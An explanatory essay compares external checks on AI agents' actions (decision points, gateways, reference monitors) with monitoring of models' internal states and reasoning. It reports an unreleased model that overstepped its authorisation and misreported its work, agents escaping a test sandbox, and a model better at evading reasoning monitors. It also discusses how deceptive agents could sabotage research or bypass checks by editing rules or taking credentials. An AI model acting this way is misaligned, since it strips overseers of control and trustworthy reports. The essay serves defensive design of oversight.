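# External checks on what AI systems do, as distinct from monitoring of their internal states

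## Two places to govern an AI system: its internal states and its actions

In an external check on an AI system, a party outside the system decides whether one of the system's actions may go ahead before it takes effect. Such checks have become a practical subject because of AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them send money, publish text, release code or operate equipment. People can govern an agent through its internal states, by examining the computation that leads to its behaviour and trying to catch error or bad intent there, or through its actions, by controlling which ones take effect. A bank might well do both, but the two approaches rest on different evidence.

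### How a request becomes an effect

A language model on its own produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies which fields a request must contain. The model can then produce a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software reads the request and runs the operation. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

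OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the same loop into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application executes code with the call's arguments; the application sends the result back; and the model either answers or makes further calls. One of OpenAI's example tools issues refunds for lost orders, and no money moves until the application executes the tool's code. The application usually also holds the credentials, which are the keys and passwords that a bank or a cloud provider accepts. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent's output as the input to a mechanism that holds credentials and commits transactions.

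Developers already control the form of these requests. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, makes calls follow the schema, so that an amount arrives as a number in the field for amounts. But a schema can't establish whether anyone owes that amount. Wu and colleagues describe how a user's request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally an operation with a specific amount and recipient. That operation may differ materially from what the user asked for, and someone who approved only the plan has not seen its details.

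Four tools (web search, web fetching, code execution and a search over the available tools) are an exception to this loop because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. The operation has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response, so the customer can't stop it. For these tools, Anthropic would have to perform any check before execution.

### A running example

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent for its accounts payable. The agent reads a supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros and a message that the supplier has changed banks, then proposes to pay the invoice to the new account. Its output is a request with fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and account. The message may come from the supplier or from a fraudster posing as the supplier, and the invoice could be genuine in either case.

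The company is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI system and on whose behalf it acts. The payment is a *consequential action*, one that changes something outside the system and is hard or impossible to undo.

Suppose the company places a check between the agent and the bank. One component, the *decision point*, decides whether to allow the payment, and another, the *enforcement point*, blocks or releases it accordingly. The arrangement has *complete mediation* if every path to a payment passes through the check, including the old script the finance team still uses to upload batches of payments. It *fails closed* if it refuses the payment whenever the check is unavailable or cannot reach a decision. The decision point may require an *attestation*, a signed statement by a party other than the agent that a stated fact holds, such as confirmation from the supplier's bank of who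 owns the new account. If the check allows the payment, it can issue a *grant*, a permission limited to this one payment, usable once and for a limited time.

When no fixed rule settles a case, a *judge* has to decide. The judge can be a person or a model, and either can err. The *miss rate* is the share of inadmissible actions that a check lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of admissible actions that it stops. In this example, a miss sends 48,000 euros to a criminal, while a false block delays payment to an honest supplier. A false block is less harmful, but frequent ones give staff a reason to work around the check. Adding a second safeguard helps less if both are vulnerable to a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. If the agent and the judge read the same forged message and believe it, the company in effect has only one safeguard.

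### What each approach looks at

A model's *internal state* is the numerical activity inside it while it computes, including the representations researchers try to read from that activity. *Internal monitoring* means watching this state, or the reasoning text the model writes before answering, for signs of error or bad intent.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for tool calls, tested on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each possible tool call, the monitor averages the model's internal activity over the last 32 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then breaks that average into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Two simple classifiers, or probes, take these features as input. One estimates whether the task calls for a tool, and the other estimates whether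 the next action carries low, medium or high risk. The paper proposes that a runtime system use these scores to allow the action, send it to review, run it in a sandbox or block it.

The probe for tool need gave a stronger and steadier signal than the risk probe. The risk probe also measures something narrower than its name suggests, because its training labels track the kind of action. Tatsat and Shater assigned those labels with groups of keywords, so read-only lookups mostly count as low risk, bounded writes as medium, and authentication, outbound communication and dangerous execution as high. A payment to the supplier's real account would presumably get the same label as a payment to a fraudster's.

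In the invoice example, internal monitoring is meant to show whether the model represents the change of bank details as suspicious, whether it is computing towards an end that its operator did not set, and whether its reasoning mentions a doubt that the request leaves out. An external check is meant to establish whether the invoice matches an order and a delivery, whether the company has already paid it, whether the new account belongs to the supplier and who other than the agent has confirmed that, and whether the agent may spend 48,000 euros without a second signature. The company can do the external check without examining the model's internal states. This matters if a forged letter has deceived the agent, because its internal states may then show nothing wrong even though the payment should not be allowed.

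Tatsat and Shater propose a design that blocks an AI system's actions outside the model, based on evidence from the model's internal states.

Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is harder to classify. Like the request, it is text that an auditor can read without probes, but OpenAI's interface returns the two as separate items. The request specifies what is to happen, while the reasoning is the model's account of how it arrived there. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) discusses this difference under the heading "Explanation Is Not Authorization" and cites research in which models' stated reasoning omitted features that had influenced the answer or diverged from the process that produced it. The paper recommends checking the fields of the request against authoritative records and using the explanation as a summary at most. If the accounts-payable agent writes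 that it has confirmed the new bank details by telephone, that statement does not establish that the call took place. An external check would need evidence of the call from someone other than the agent. Reading chain of thought therefore counts as internal monitoring, even though the text is part of the model's output.

### Safeguards that resemble an external check

Training a model to behave well changes how often it proposes a bad payment, but it cannot block one that has already been proposed. Fatmi (2026) points out in *Faramesh* that better alignment, prompts and reasoning all operate before execution and cannot enforce a refusal when a request reaches a system able to carry it out. Ciappa, in *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, dismisses such methods as "behavioral nudges". This understates their value, since a check that lets through a fixed share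 of bad proposals will let through fewer when the agent makes fewer. But behaving well is different from being authorised to act. In Ciappa's example, an agency that sends a carefully and ethically worded letter denying someone a benefit still violates due process if nobody authorised the denial.

Text filters inspect what a model reads or writes for forbidden content. The request to pay the invoice contains an amount and an account number, and a filter for abusive language or leaked secrets would not flag either. In practice, the line between text filters and external checks is blurred, because products sold as guardrails may also validate the arguments of a tool call or block the call, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Such a guardrail is an external check if it is outside the agent and the payment cannot bypass it.

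Logs come closer still to an external check and are the easiest to mistake for one. An audit architecture proposed on the document site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would link a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, the authorisation and the execution in one trail. The company could use that trail to find out exactly who accepted the changed account, but only after the money had gone. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) lists monitoring, audit logs, dashboards and rollback among mechanisms that do not suffice by themselves. It also lists a signed record of approval, even one dated before the action, if the executing system could have issued the record itself or carried on without it. B. calls the result a surrogate boundary. The signature proves that a decision existed,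 but not that anything depended on it.

Finally, an audit of the developer examines the organisation's tests, staff and procedures for releasing a model. Audits happen at intervals, and their findings apply to every customer of the model at once. In aviation, an airworthiness certificate covers an aircraft over a period of service, while a clearance from air traffic control covers one departure. Ciappa compares AI with aviation and lists the two together as if they did the same job. An external check is like a clearance because it covers a single action. Even an excellent audit of the agent's developer would not settle the question of the supplier's bank account.

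### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "admissibility" and "execution boundary" recur in this literature without a settled meaning. Wu and colleagues define an execution boundary as the last point at which someone can still deny a proposed action, within a declared class of actions, before it has an external effect. Fatmi uses the term "Action Authorization Boundary". B.'s "external admission boundary" is stricter than either because it requires the authority to allow the action to lie outside the trust domain of whatever executes it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) states the shared idea most plainly, treating a model's outputs as proposals that need validation rather than as commands.

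Authors also differ over what makes an action admissible. For Ciappa, it depends on delegated authority, meaning whether this system may act in this domain at this moment. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) bases admissibility on the boundary the action crosses, and lists ten attributes of that crossing, including who owns the destination, whether the destination is public and whether the action is reversible. On that view, the same payment tool call can be admissible for the supplier's old account and inadmissible for the new one. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) also considers earlier requests, because a series of requests can be harmful even if each one is valid on its own.

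Most of the underlying ideas are older than language models. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, traces the decision point and the enforcement point to an earlier internet protocol, the Common Open Policy Service. Fernandez names two other ancestors. One is the reference monitor, a component from classical computer security that mediates every access. The other is the admission controller in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. Admission controllers reject bad requests before they change anything in the cluster. This history makes Wu and colleagues' account of what is new more believable than Fatmi's. Fatmi claims that the boundary for agents cannot be derived from existing identity systems, logs or protocols. Wu and colleagues claim as new only a contract that joins existing mechanisms, and say that current authorisation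 languages and monitors could implement it.

None of these texts has much formal standing. Those by Wu and colleagues, Fatmi and Fernandez are preprints, which can be posted without peer review. Wu and colleagues work for a security company in Chengdu, and Fatmi is at Faramesh Labs, which is named after the system the paper describes. Ciappa, a consultant, submitted the article to law and technology journals but published it on Substack in January 2026 without waiting for their reviews. The "Draft Standard" label on Fernandez's paper is the author's own.

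The evidence in these papers also varies. Fatmi promises a "formal guarantee" of enforcement that no agent can bypass, and supports it with a benchmark on a single workstation, where all 10,000 direct calls that tried to skip the check failed. Yet by Fatmi's own coverage measure, about 7 in 10,000 execution attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permission, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests that the test injected. Fernandez used a model checker to search more than four billion states of a two-agent model of the protocol and found no violation of the safety properties. This is evidence about the design, but not about any company's installation of it. Wu and colleagues report that their reference software, which covers one kind of financial transfer, matched all 34 static test cases and 15 further checks, and they state that this does not show readiness for production.

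B.'s and Zagarella's texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF. Such a draft is valid for six months at most and, under its standard preamble, should be cited only as "work in progress". B.'s draft expires on 17 November 2026. The IETF's tracker lists Zagarella's, updated in August 2026, as an individual submission with no stream and no intended status. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads did, however, adopt *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft on how agents prove who they are and obtain access, which a successor document has since replaced. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on a text, which is still some way short of a standard.

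## Why govern actions and leave the reasoning alone

In the invoice example, a forged letter can deceive the agent without leaving anything suspicious in its internal state. This is one reason to check the payment rather than the agent, and advocates of external checks give several others. Some of these depend on the present limits of research into models' internals and would weaken if that research succeeded, while others would hold even if people could read a model's reasoning perfectly.

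### The precedent of doctors and finance officers

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that AI agents can be governed the way institutions govern people with dangerous powers, by setting conditions on their actions. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a separate source, but nobody inspects the doctor's deliberation. Its premises are that institutions have long controlled powerful people this way without seeing their reasoning, and that an AI agent resembles such a person in the ways that matter. The paper also offers a proof-of-concept program and two worked examples in support, but neither measures how well the method works, so the argument relies mostly on the institutional precedent.

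The second premise is only partly true, because courts examine intent all the time. Murder differs from manslaughter largely in the killer's state of mind, and fraud requires an intention to deceive. A doctor whose paperwork is flawless can still go to prison for knowingly supplying a drug dealer. Courts can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from messages, money, testimony and patterns of conduct, usually after the harm. A company following this precedent would therefore need both conditions that decide whether an act may go ahead and an inquiry into intent that helps decide who answers for it later.

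Professionals also face pressures that aren't tied to any single act. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, lists pay, promotion, discipline, professional socialisation and supervision among the ways organisations try to align officials with their purposes, and calls them costly and imperfect. Conditions on prescribing can be fairly light because most doctors who meet them have spent years in training, value their reputations and aren't trying to get around the rules. An AI agent has been trained differently, but it has no licence or career to lose, and any fine falls on its operator. If anything, this suggests that conditions on agents should be stricter than those on people. It doesn't support replacing training and supervision with conditions.

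### Whether anyone can show that deception is absent

Interpretability is research into how the activity inside a neural network produces its output. The best-known case for it is *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amodei starts by arguing that all outward evidence has a weakness, since a deceptive model would behave well when watched. Testing its behaviour for deceit is like asking people whether they are terrorists, in that the answers may be informative but are unreliable. Amodei also thinks that opacity has kept the debate about AI risk stuck, because nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought and both sides have only theoretical arguments.

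Amodei proposed an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing flaws such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Researchers at Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They had also traced some circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which leads to Austin. In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model for other teams to find. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

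He estimates, however, that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3 per cent of them. The argument for separation rests on gaps like this. A company that wants to approve a consequential action because the model's internal state looks clean needs evidence that deception is absent, not just that no detector has gone off. Present methods can't supply that evidence, so approval should rest on something other than the model's internal state.

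Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of mechanistic interpretability (the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the components and circuits responsible for a behaviour), has come to a similar view of the methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

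There are several reasons to be pessimistic about interpreting a model's internal states. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single concept may be spread across many of them, and the tools for separating concepts leave part of the activity unexplained. Researchers have no known correct interpretation to compare theirs with, so they must judge progress by proxies. Models seem to contain some clean structure but also many half-learned rules and special cases, and much of the best work concerns small or outdated models. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the known tools miss it. Most importantly, finding a circuit for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model has none. Nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough, because the deception could be in the rest.

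Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want interpretability to play a larger part in governance, so the weaknesses they list carry more weight. They cite research suggesting that several valid explanations may fit the same behaviour, so finding one would not settle how the model works. The features researchers extract can differ between training runs. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny.

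Suppose that one payment request in 1,000 arises from deceptive reasoning, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of honest requests. About one in twelve flagged requests would be deceptive, compared with about one in 20,000 of those that passed. Such a detector would be well worth having. But the 95 per cent has to come from tests on deception that researchers already know about, often because they planted it. If the agent's deception takes another form, or the agent has learned to avoid the detector, the one in 20,000 figure no longer applies, and the company couldn't tell this from the scan itself.

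By late 2026, the easiest kind of internal monitoring, reading the model's written reasoning, had become less dependable for frontier models. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, monitors can use its flagship model's reasoning substantially less well than before. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Thezvi thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now. Tatsat and Shater built a risk probe for tool calls that reads the model's internal activity, but it learned to recognise kinds of action, a much easier task than recognising deceit.

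So a clean scan can't yet justify a payment, although this may change, since Amodei's target date has not arrived. The argument shows only that internal evidence should not be sufficient for approval, which is less than its advocates sometimes want. A company could still use that evidence to refuse a request or review it again. A weak detector adds protection as long as it fails in different cases from the other safeguards, and a company can use a probe that takes little compute to choose which requests get a more intensive review.

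### Facts that are not in the model

Whether an action is right often depends on facts that someone else holds. A licensing body knows whether a doctor's registration is valid today, and a supplier's bank knows who owns a new account. Inspecting a model can reveal at most how the model represents such a fact, so however good inspection becomes, someone still has to consult the register or the bank. Salfeld-Nebgen raises this point against training, behavioural monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment), because none of them observes the deciding fact.

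If an agent consulted the register itself, the company would have only the agent's word for the result. An external check queries the source directly or requires an attestation that the agent can carry but not forge. This argument does not depend on any weakness of interpretability, and it is the best of the five for ordinary business use.

Governing actions alone achieves less than it first appears to. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, the policy checks that the patient is an adult, that a drug-interaction service has given clearance and that the prescriber holds the right registration. A prescription could meet all of these conditions even if the patient doesn't need the drug. Deciding whether the drug is a good idea takes clinical judgement, so somebody must examine the patient or the reasoning, preferably both. External sources can also be wrong, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a signature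 proves that a source vouched for a fact but not that the fact is true.

### Replacing the model and keeping the check

Most companies rent their models. They can see the requests a model produces but not its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity. A probe also has to be trained on a particular model's activity, and Sengupta and colleagues report that features do not stay consistent across training runs and architectures. A check on requests needs only the request and some outside records, so it can cover a closed model and stay in place when the company switches to another. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent reads the requirements for an action when it is about to act, so the company can add a rule without altering the agent.

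External checks are easier to maintain than internal monitoring when models change quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anyone using a probe to monitor the first model's internal states would have had to at least revalidate it for the second. An accounts-payable rule that a supplier's bank must confirm a new account would have needed no change.

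However, the same rule may not work as well on a new model. A more capable agent can find a route to the payment system that its predecessor missed, or learn which requests a judge tends to approve. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when agents escaped a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models. The company now has its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, to see whether the containment still holds. An operator that changes models would be wise to test its payment check in a similar way.

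Lack of access to a model's weights matters more to a hospital or an insurer that pays to use the model than to a developer or an auditor. Developers already have the weights, and a government could require them to give an auditor access, so an auditor's lack of access is a policy choice.

### Authority, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Permission to act has to come from somebody entitled to give it, and good intentions do not create that entitlement, as Ciappa's example of the benefit letter shows. So even complete evidence about a model's intentions can't establish that it has permission. If the company requires a second signature on payments above 20,000 euros, an agent that sincerely wants to help a struggling supplier still may not send 48,000 euros on its own.

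Even granting all of this, a developer might not need a separate check if it could train a model to respect the limits of its authority so reliably that the check would catch nothing. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is useful evidence on whether training can be that reliable.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also criticised how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal had reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the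 plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which is based on the Journal's report, says that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The trade-off might arise here because training that rewards persistence teaches a model to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. This is only a guess, since OpenAI said that it still had to investigate the cause.

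The public evidence consists of a company's statements and press accounts of its internal tests. None of it includes a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model overstepped or whether an ordinary permission check would have stopped it. One model's failure also does not prove that training can never ensure that models stay within scope. The case does show that a new version can be worse at staying within scope while improving in other ways, even at a company that was measuring this and cared enough to cancel a launch. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before customers had the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the system card (the safety documentation a developer publishes with a model), as quoted by thezvi, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations but a greater tendency to omit known obstacles when reporting on work. That is a concern for any company that treats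 the agent's own report as proof of what it did.

OpenAI does not treat training as sufficient. It writes that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means the effort to give a model the aims its developers intend. It therefore restricts what models can reach. But OpenAI, which has the fullest access to these models, also monitors their reasoning and actions in every internal deployment that uses tools.

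### The case for building governance on the reasoning

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs would make internal evidence central. They argue that training on human feedback improves a model's outputs but leaves its internal logic unverified, so a model may produce the right answers while pursuing the wrong objective. Auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence of what causes the behaviour, which mechanistic interpretability can produce by experiment. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher runs a model on a normal input and a corrupted one, then copies part of the internal activity from the normal run into the corrupted run. If this restores the right answer, that part of the network helps cause it.

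Sengupta and colleagues want developers to design models for this kind of inspection, with separable modules, permanent logs of internal states and a record of where each representation came from. An auditor could then trace a decision to the circuit behind it, an insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and a buyer could require traceability by contract. They also suggest that a regulator could confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms.

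Discrimination shows a limit of external checks. A bank's agent may refuse a loan to an applicant whose income falls just below a discretionary threshold, and the refusal may satisfy every condition the bank has set. The refusal is still unlawful if the agent would have approved the same application from someone of another ethnicity. Checking that request alone would not reveal the discrimination, though comparing many decisions might.

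Tools for inspecting a model's reasoning are not ready for regulatory use. Sengupta and colleagues concede that activation patching does not yet scale to frontier models and that the work takes scarce experts and a great deal of computing. They also describe how people can manipulate SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's decisions after the fact, so that it credits harmless factors and hides the model's reliance on a sensitive one. An auditor who trusted such an explanation could certify a model that discriminates. Amodei considers interpretability urgent but does not want governments to mandate scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require of companies. He favours a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test its models.

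Caputo's challenge goes deeper, because it reinterprets the precedent of the professions. Since 1887, when Congress created the first modern federal regulator, for the railways, American courts have had to oversee experts whose work they could not easily follow, and they have responded by requiring records, stated reasons and disclosure. Caputo treats these as substitutes for seeing how the experts actually reached their decisions. When an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that the reasons on the form produced the denial, and psychological research suggests that the examiner may not know either. Officials therefore become accountable for what they say they did, and skilled ones learn to write files that survive review.

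The procedures that substitute for reading minds also take a lot of time and work. Caputo cites a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. If institutions governed acts because they could not read minds, that reason would not apply to machines whose internals people can inspect. Interpretability might one day show that a model's stated reason was a pretext, or that the model had considered an alternative someone raised in a comment. Courts could then review the substance of a decision, and some of the procedure could become unnecessary.

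Caputo describes this as speculative and accepts that the techniques may stall. Some procedure would remain even if they succeeded, because hearings and comment periods also let people take part and give decisions legitimacy. The argument still weakens the precedent, because it gives a good explanation of why institutions left reasoning alone that doesn't depend on reasoning being irrelevant. It weakens the arguments from outside facts and from authority much less, since an agency whose reasoning was perfectly readable would still need correct information about the claimant and statutory authority.

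Whether a check can ignore an agent's reasoning depends on the kind of action. If an agent pays a supplier 48,000 euros, its reasons for paying make no difference to whether the company owes the money. But a benefit denial, a hiring decision or a loan refusal can be wrongful because of the reason for it, so a check that ignores the reasoning behind such decisions leaves out something the law requires.

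### When an admissible act serves a bad purpose

A doctor can write a prescription that meets every formal requirement but intend it for an illegitimate use. Salfeld-Nebgen raises this case as an objection to the model and concedes that the model does not prevent the equivalent in AI. An agent may request a properly governed action for the wrong reason, or break a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. For example, a compromised purchasing agent might register a new supplier in March, order consulting services in April, record them as delivered in May and pay the invoice in June. If each step has its paperwork and the company checks each one separately, it will pay a supplier that exists only to receive the money.

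The concession is in tension with another of Salfeld-Nebgen's claims, that the model is particularly relevant to rogue agents that pursue hostile aims while staying within their authorised scope. The model helps against such an agent when a required fact is false and an independent source shows this, but it does not help by itself if the agent is patient enough to make all the required facts true.

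Defenders of external checks have some good replies. If a payment settles a real debt to the right creditor, the company loses nothing even if the agent had a bad motive, so well-chosen conditions limit the damage that any motive can do. A policy can also depend on history. Salfeld-Nebgen lets it require a receipt for an earlier governed action, and Fernandez's protocol takes previous requests into account. In the purchasing example, a rule that someone outside the agent's control must confirm the delivery would break the chain in May. For unusual patterns that no rule covers, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends human review.

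These replies work best when the harm is a loss the company can describe in advance. They are weaker when an action gives the agent lasting power, as when it creates an account or changes code that other systems run. Such a step can be useful and properly approved, and dangerous only because of what the agent means to do next. Evidence about the agent's purpose would then add something that conditions on the act do not, even if it only helped a reviewer decide where to look. Experiments have begun to measure how much the model's reasoning helps judges.

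### When the harm never takes the form of a governed act

An agent can also do harm just by talking. Suppose the accounts-payable agent can't change a supplier's bank details but can chat with the finance officer who can. It falsely tells her that it has called the supplier and confirmed the new account. The agent has only sent a message, and she makes the change herself with full authority.

In this case, the company can solve the problem by attaching the condition to the payment and applying it to everyone, so that the bank must confirm who owns the account whether a person or an agent requests the transfer. The lie then achieves nothing, because the bank's confirmation is required even if the officer believes the lie. An external check can stop persuasion from having an effect whenever the persuaded person must later pass through the check.

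A chatbot may talk a user out of taking a prescribed medicine or into believing a falsehood about an election, and often the harm occurs without a later payment, release or signature that could be checked. A company could try to treat every message as a consequential action. But Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the overhead of collecting attestations limits the method for routine, high-volume operations, and few sentences in a conversation can be checked against a register. In practice the company would need a person or model to judge the text, which brings it back to content filters and their errors. Advocates of external checks should concede this category of harm, because their method governs what an agent does through controlled channels, and the influence of its words on a reader lies mostly outside them.

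Research by AI systems raises the same problem in a less obvious form. In the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI considers how a model might corrupt research that later decisions depend on. The model could alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. This work may look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, yet compromise the safety measures for future models. A laboratory could require proof that a new model had passed its tests before release, but those tests might be part of the corrupted research. Reading the model's reasoning might reveal the sabotage if the model had written down its intention. Having someone else repeat the experiment would be more reliable, but the laboratory would have to pay for the work twice.

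## Where the check sits and what must pass through it

An external check governs only what an agent does through controlled channels, so its value depends on whether the agent can also act through uncontrolled ones. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and most recent proposals for AI agents use their solution.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that the main unsolved danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write a program to seize control of the operating system. The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may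 do. It required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

An agent that can write and run its own scripts has much the same powers as this malicious user, whether the agent is hostile, deceived or mistaken. The requirements therefore apply well to such agents, although each is harder for a company to meet than it first seems.

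A check that is always invoked allows no exceptions for convenience. Anderson adds that if an operator suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The accounts-payable company has such a program, the finance team's old script for uploading batches of payments. The company can route the script through the check, retire it, or protect it as carefully as the check. Protecting the script achieves little if the agent can edit the file of payments that the script uploads.

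To make the check tamper-proof, the company has to keep the agent away from the check's code, keys and rules, and from the records the check consults. An agent that runs on the same machine and under the same account as the check may be able to change all four. The check would then be what B. calls a surrogate boundary, because the agent could overwrite the check's decisions or approve its own actions. Companies may overlook the rules, because an agent that maintains software can have a good reason to open the repository where they are stored, and one edit there could raise the payment limit.

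Anderson uses GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, to show why the mechanism must be small. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but this restriction did not apply whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system itself was too large to verify as a reference monitor, since it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

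Some of the new checks are much smaller. The security core of the reference software in *CONTINUITY* (2026) is 1,523 lines long. *Agenra* (2026) describes a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that code has certain properties. The core checks each tool call against the state of the task and deducts it from a quota before the tool runs. Anyone relying on the core must still trust much that the proofs don't cover, including the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data came from and the behaviour of outside tools. They must also trust the reviewer's judgement, because the core can confirm that an approval exists but not that it was right.

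A language model can't meet the size requirement, since nobody can test billions of learned numbers completely. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the model out of the part of the system that has to be trustworthy. The model judges only the cases that written rules leave open, and it can never overturn a refusal by those rules. This limits the damage a mistaken or manipulated model can do.

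Three years after Anderson's study, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder) set out a classic list of security design principles. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, had become a staple of security practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Those two principles correspond closely to two of Anderson's three requirements, so vendors who claim that their checks for agents meet those requirements should have to show how.

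### Three places to put the check

A company can put the check inside the agent's own loop, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the resource the action affects, such as a bank or a database. The choice determines who needs to hold the credentials and how the agent might get around the check.

| Placement | Who holds the credentials | What information reaches the check | Which paths avoid it |
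|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's loop | The agent's own software | The tool, its arguments and the conversation that led to the request | Scripts the agent writes, and any other action outside the loop |
| Gateway | The gateway | Each request sent through it, and any records the gateway can consult | Credentials stored elsewhere, direct network access, administrative interfaces |
| At the resource | The resource controls access and demands a signed permission for each action | Every request to that resource, whoever sends it, and the resource's own records | Other resources that can produce the same effect, and the resource's own administrators |

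Developers usually build the loop with an agent framework, a software package that passes messages between the model and its tools. Frameworks commonly let a person approve an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully delivered what the controls' names imply. In all five that offer approval before an action, another action in the same run could take effect while the framework waited for the person's answer, so a rejection could come too late. Khan ran these tests without an AI model, so the weakness lies in how the frameworks handle tasks. The frameworks came with no formal guarantee of anything stronger, but a finance officer who clicks "reject" would reasonably expect that no money will move.

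The one advantage of a check inside the loop is that it can use the whole conversation and the exact arguments of each tool call. But it shares a process with the software it is meant to control, and any code that runs in that process may be able to use the credentials directly.

A gateway can keep the credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its payment request to the gateway, which checks the request, adds the key that the bank accepts and forwards it. If the agent can find another copy of that key in a configuration file, it can bypass the gateway. *ZeroGate* (2026) therefore requires that the gateway alone hold the credentials. It also requires that the request sent out be exactly the one that passed the check. *ZeroGate* acknowledges that its own research software falls short of these requirements when the holder of an access token is hostile.

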